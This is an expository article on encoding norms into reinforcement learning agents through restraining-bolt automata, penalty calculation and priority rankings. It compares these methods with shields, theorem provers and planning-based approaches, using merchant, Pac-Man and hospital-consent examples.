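A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once another obligation has been violated. In the AIhub article's example, a driver should keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

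Temporal logic has trouble with such pairs if a designer puts both rules into one formula. Neufeld and colleagues' merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it must unload its goods and not fight. The combined rule is

G ¬danger ∧ G((danger ∧ attack) → unload).

Once the merchant has entered a dangerous area, the formula is false whatever it does next. It loses the same amount whether it unloads or fights, and fighting lets it keep its goods. A normative restraining bolt gives each rule its own automaton and penalty. Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties at 5 for danger and 120 for keeping the goods. If a visit to a dangerous area takes one step, the totals are:

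| What the merchant does | Penalty for danger | Penalty for keeping the goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| enters and unloads | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| enters and fights | −5 | −120 | −125 |

The separate penalties rank all three options in the intended order. A single reward machine could give the same rewards, so the difficulty comes from reducing both rules to one yes-or-no verdict, not from using automata.

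In the experiment, the merchant trained for 5,000 episodes on a map with one dangerous area it had to cross and another it could avoid. It unloaded its goods in the area it had to cross and went around the other, although the route through the other offered more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the reset, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the second area. In two other tests, the merchant used a permission to take wood only once, and chose a shorter, less profitable route to reach the market before sunset. The paper shows one path for each set of norms and does not report how often the agents broke them.

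### Pac-Man under three rules

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, provide the missing numbers. They trained neural networks to play a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man with two ghosts. The player wins by eating all the food pellets, and for a short time after eating a power pellet it can also eat ghosts, for 200 points each. The maximum score is 1,795, of which four ghosts account for 800. The tests combined three rules:

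- *Vegan.* Eat no ghosts.
- *Hungry.* Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- *Stop.* After eating a ghost, give up a turn.

"Hungry" conflicts with "vegan" and takes priority over it. "Stop" is a contrary-to-duty rule for players that have broken "vegan". The learning algorithms were DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The table gives the average number of violations per game over 20 trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games:

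| Rules in force | Algorithm | Hungry | Vegan | Stop | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% | 1,498 |
| vegan | DQN | | 0.009 | | 93% | 869 |
| hungry | PPO | 0.06 | | | 83% | 1,441 |
| hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | | 82% | 909 |
| hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | | 18% | 44 |
| hungry, vegan, stop | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |
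| hungry, vegan, stop | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0 | 77% | 856 |

The ideal player under "hungry" and "vegan" eats exactly one ghost per game. The PPO agents came close, but the DQN agents usually ate no ghosts, often broke the more important rule and lost most of their games. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore affect behaviour as much as the norms do.

Both kinds of agent almost always obeyed "stop". However, an agent loses only about one point by giving up a turn, whereas the merchant has to give up its goods. The "stop" rule therefore tests whether the agent remembers the violation more than whether it will make a sacrifice.

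The agents in the table received 83 numerical features of the game and the states of the automata. When DQN agents learned from screen images instead, they followed "vegan" even more reliably, with 0.0009 violations per game. But none learned to play well under the conflicting rules. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between passing up a ghost and receiving the penalty when the score reaches 100.

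### When a penalty is too small

An agent will accept a finite penalty if the gain is large enough. Suppose a shortcut through a single-track section gives a train a reward of 20 but causes a conflict 15% of the time, with a penalty of 100. The expected value is 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 5, so the train takes the shortcut. The penalty would have to exceed 20/0.15 ≈ 133 to prevent this. If the chance of conflict were 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000.

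The merchant's penalties have the same weakness. Suppose each item it carries will bring 100 at the market, and ignore discounting and any penalty for unloading elsewhere. With one item, fighting is worth 100 − 125 = −25 and unloading is worth −5, so the merchant unloads. With two items, fighting is worth 200 − 125 = 75, so it fights.

The best reply is to calculate the penalties. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as a separate objective, and the designer ranks the norms by priority. An algorithm first finds the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of penalties. From these, it picks the policy that breaks the top norm least, then the second norm least, and so on. A linear program then finds the smallest penalties under which this policy beats all the others. For the merchant, the results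 were:

| Norms | Penalties |
|---|---|
| reach the market before sunset (first priority); avoid danger | 15.5; 57.5 |
| avoid danger; unload when attacked | 2.9; 67.7 |
| do not take wood | 88.1 |

In the first row, the more important norm has the smaller penalty. The merchant is already paid for reaching the market, so a small penalty for being late is enough. The penalty for entering danger has to be larger because it must outweigh the extra resources on the dangerous route. The size of a penalty therefore depends on what the agent would gain from a violation, and a reader cannot infer from it how serious the violation is.

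Neufeld and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under these penalties minimises violations in order of priority. The guarantee applies to the environment for which the program calculated the penalties, so if the price of ore doubled, a penalty of 57.5 might no longer keep the merchant out of danger. The policy also minimises the discounted number of violations rather than the plain number. With γ = 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, which is less than one violation now, so the optimal policy may be the one that breaks the norm twice. A designer who wants to minimise the plain number would need a discount factor close to 1.

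The calculation also takes a lot of time and memory. For the two norms in the first row, it took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory on a small grid. For Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues instead searched for good penalties by trial and error, testing 100 combinations for each set of norms and training five policies per combination. The longest training runs took about five hours of computing time per policy, which comes to about 2,500 hours for one set of norms, and the search gives no guarantee.

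### Conflicts and strict priorities

Ranking the norms resolves conflicts that penalties alone might not. The merchant cannot reach the market without crossing at least one dangerous area. With only the ban on entering dangerous areas, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. When the sunset norm takes priority over the ban, the merchant crosses one dangerous area and avoids the other.

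A strict ranking of norms can go wrong when every useful action carries some risk. The 2026 paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose top priority is to avoid collisions. If the risk of a collision is zero in the garage and slightly above zero on the road, the car never leaves the garage, because lower-ranked norms and the passenger's wishes only decide between options with equal collision risk.

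Neufeld and colleagues therefore allow trade-offs between norms. They give each norm a weight bʷ, where w is its rank, and look for the penalties whose policy has the best weighted score. In Pac-Man, b was 10, so "hungry" had a weight of 100 and the norm below it a weight of 10. Reducing compliance with "hungry" by 1 percentage point is worthwhile if it raises compliance with the lower norm by more than 10 points. Under a strict ranking, no improvement in compliance with the lower norm would justify this. When the lower norm banned only orange ghosts, raising b made agents break "hungry" slightly less often but break the ban much more often.

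Someone has to choose b, and so decide how many minor violations are as bad as one serious one. Strict priority avoids that decision, but under it the car stays in the garage.

### Permissions and norms that change

Neufeld and colleagues treat a permission as an exception to a ban. In the 2024 experiment, the merchant receives a penalty of 100 for taking wood. A second automaton gives back 100 if the merchant takes wood when it has none, so the first piece carries no net penalty.

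This works only if the refund never occurs without the matching penalty. If the designer forgot to mention trees and wrote "extracts something while it has no wood", the merchant would earn 100 extra for every piece of ore. Pac-Man has a smaller gap, in a set of rules that bans eating either ghost but permits eating the blue one. If the player ate both ghosts in the same step, the refund would cancel the single penalty, and the player would not be punished for eating the orange ghost. A designer can close such gaps by writing the exception into the ban, as in "takes wood while it already has some", but then has to rewrite the norm whenever an exception changes.

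Norms may also change after training. In the 2025 method, the agent learns separate Q-values for the task and for each norm, and chooses the action with the best weighted sum of these values. The designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0. In the experiment, the permission to take wood began after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from a later one, and then obeyed the ban again.

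Acting on the new sum can improve on the old policy under the new norms, but finding the best policy may require more training, because the stored Q-values are based on the agent following its old policy after the next action. Suppose somebody lifts the ban on dangerous areas, and the best route now leads through two of them. The value of entering the first area is still based on the merchant avoiding the second.

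### What counts as harm or consent

Obligations, bans and permissions regulate behaviour. Constitutive norms define what an action counts as, such as "a signature counts as acceptance of the contract". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) includes constitutive norms in a system where a theorem prover checks the agent's behaviour. The normative restraining bolts of 2026 cover only norms that regulate behaviour.

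A designer can put simple "counts as" rules in the labelling function. If breaking a decoration counts as damage, the function adds the event "damage" whenever it detects "decoration". If the rule depends on history, as when a reply counts as acceptance only after an offer, an extra machine state can record the offer. Eight basic events give 256 possible labels, so a theorem prover could work out the consequences of every label before training.

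However, this moves much of the moral judgement out of the machine. Suppose a hospital robot must not share a patient's record without consent. A machine with two states, "no consent yet" and "consent given", can penalise a violation by 100. Two labelling functions might define consent differently:

| What happened before the robot shared the record | Any sign of agreement counts | Only informed agreement counts |
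|---|---|---|
| the patient read the request and agreed | 0 | 0 |
| the patient ticked a box without reading the form | 0 | −100 |
| the patient nodded while heavily sedated | 0 | −100 |

The reward machine is the same in both columns. A more accurate camera would not settle the disagreement, because both functions could detect exactly what they define and still differ. The machine only enforces that consent comes before sharing, which was never in dispute. Its structure also involves a judgement, because a patient can never withdraw consent if no arrow leads back from "consent given".

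"Harm" is harder still. A surgeon's incision damages the body, but most people would not call it harm if the patient needed the operation. Whether Albert's campfire in the doomed forest harmed anyone depends on how harm is defined. A machine for G ¬harm needs only one line of logic, and nearly all the ethical judgment goes into defining the event. The railway norm avoids this problem because "stuck" and "reached its target" are physical facts that people with different moral views can check.

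A defender can reply that written law also separates a rule from the definition of its terms. A statute requires "reasonable care", and courts decide what is reasonable. Keeping the definition in one place also shows critics where to object, and a hospital can revise its definition of consent without changing the rule, though the policy would need retraining. But a defender who argues this way concedes that the automaton can enforce a moral judgement only after somebody has made it.

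### Other ways to impose norms

Theorem provers are strongest at handling priorities and "counts as" rules, which automata handle poorly. Neufeld's prover uses a logic in which one rule can override another, so a designer can state both directly. The agent receives a punishment when its behaviour does not comply. The learner treats compliance as a separate objective, and Neufeld reports that the punishments work regardless of their size. According to the 2024 paper, the method takes a lot of computation and does not cover norms that extend over time. A reward machine could supply the memory these norms need by passing its state to the prover as a fact, such as "the train has an unmet duty to turn off".

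Planning offers another approach. A method called policy fixes changes as few of the agent's decisions as possible to restore compliance, and OFTEN-DEEPRL builds such fixes into deep reinforcement learning. Neufeld and colleagues compared published results for both with their own in Pac-Man:

| Method | Violations per game, no ghosts allowed | Violations per game, blue ghost allowed |
|---|---|---|
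| normative restraining bolts, PPO | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| normative restraining bolts, DQN | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| policy fixes | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The bolts did clearly better than the planning methods on the simple ban, but the results with the permission were mixed. The bolts used more training data, while the planning methods need an abstract model of the environment. The planning methods also handle only norms that require the agent to keep something true, so the comparison leaves out the deadline and contrary-to-duty rules.

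An automaton can also block forbidden actions. In a talk on logic and reinforcement learning, Alechina describes a shield that intercepts unsafe actions, so that the learned policy is guaranteed to satisfy the specification. Alechina and Logan's course on declarative specifications lists safety guarantees that hold even during learning as one of the benefits. Blocking can provide such guarantees, but penalties do not, because an agent usually has to break a norm during training to discover the penalty. Blocking is less suitable for norms that the agent must sometimes break. If every route to the market leads through danger, a strict shield keeps the merchant at home, and a contrary-to-duty rule never applies.

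Makarova and Abbas build the norms into the search for a policy. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), their agent learns to complete a mission while avoiding states that violate the norms, and its policy is at least locally optimal. This removes the need to choose a penalty, but a locally optimal policy may be far from the best one that obeys the norms. The same paper warns that an agent learning norms from observed behaviour may mistake a convenient habit for a norm, and that many such false norms make the real ones hard to identify.

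All these methods assume that somebody has settled the rules, while argumentation addresses disagreement about them. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), includes the Jiminy advisor, which uses norms and arguments to reach moral agreements among stakeholders. In the hospital, a manager might argue that a ticked box is consent, and a patients' representative might object that nobody reads the form. If the manager has no answer, the manager's argument fails. This procedure could decide which definition of consent the labelling function uses. The outcome still depends on who may take part and which arguments they think of, and the agent needs some other method to learn to follow it.

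Muskalla's reason-based approach also starts before the reward is defined. A reward machine could not derive a new duty, such as reinforcing the dam, because it penalises only what its designer listed. But Muskalla's causal models lack the running memory needed to track a deadline.

| Approach | Effect on the agent | Norms with deadlines | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| normative restraining bolts | penalises violations | yes | formulas, labels, penalties or priorities |
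| theorem prover | penalises non-compliance | no | a logical rule base |
| policy fixes | changes a few decisions | no | an abstract model and rules |
| shield | blocks actions | yes, if the automaton tracks them | labels and an automaton |
| Muskalla's causal models | derive new duties | no | causal equations and reasons |

Automata have practical advantages. A critic can read the rule "turn off before the conflict" without knowing anything about the agent's neural network. The machine state records whether a duty is in force or an earlier one has been broken, which someone judging each action on its own would miss. The automaton that trains an agent can also audit it by counting how often the agent breaks each norm.
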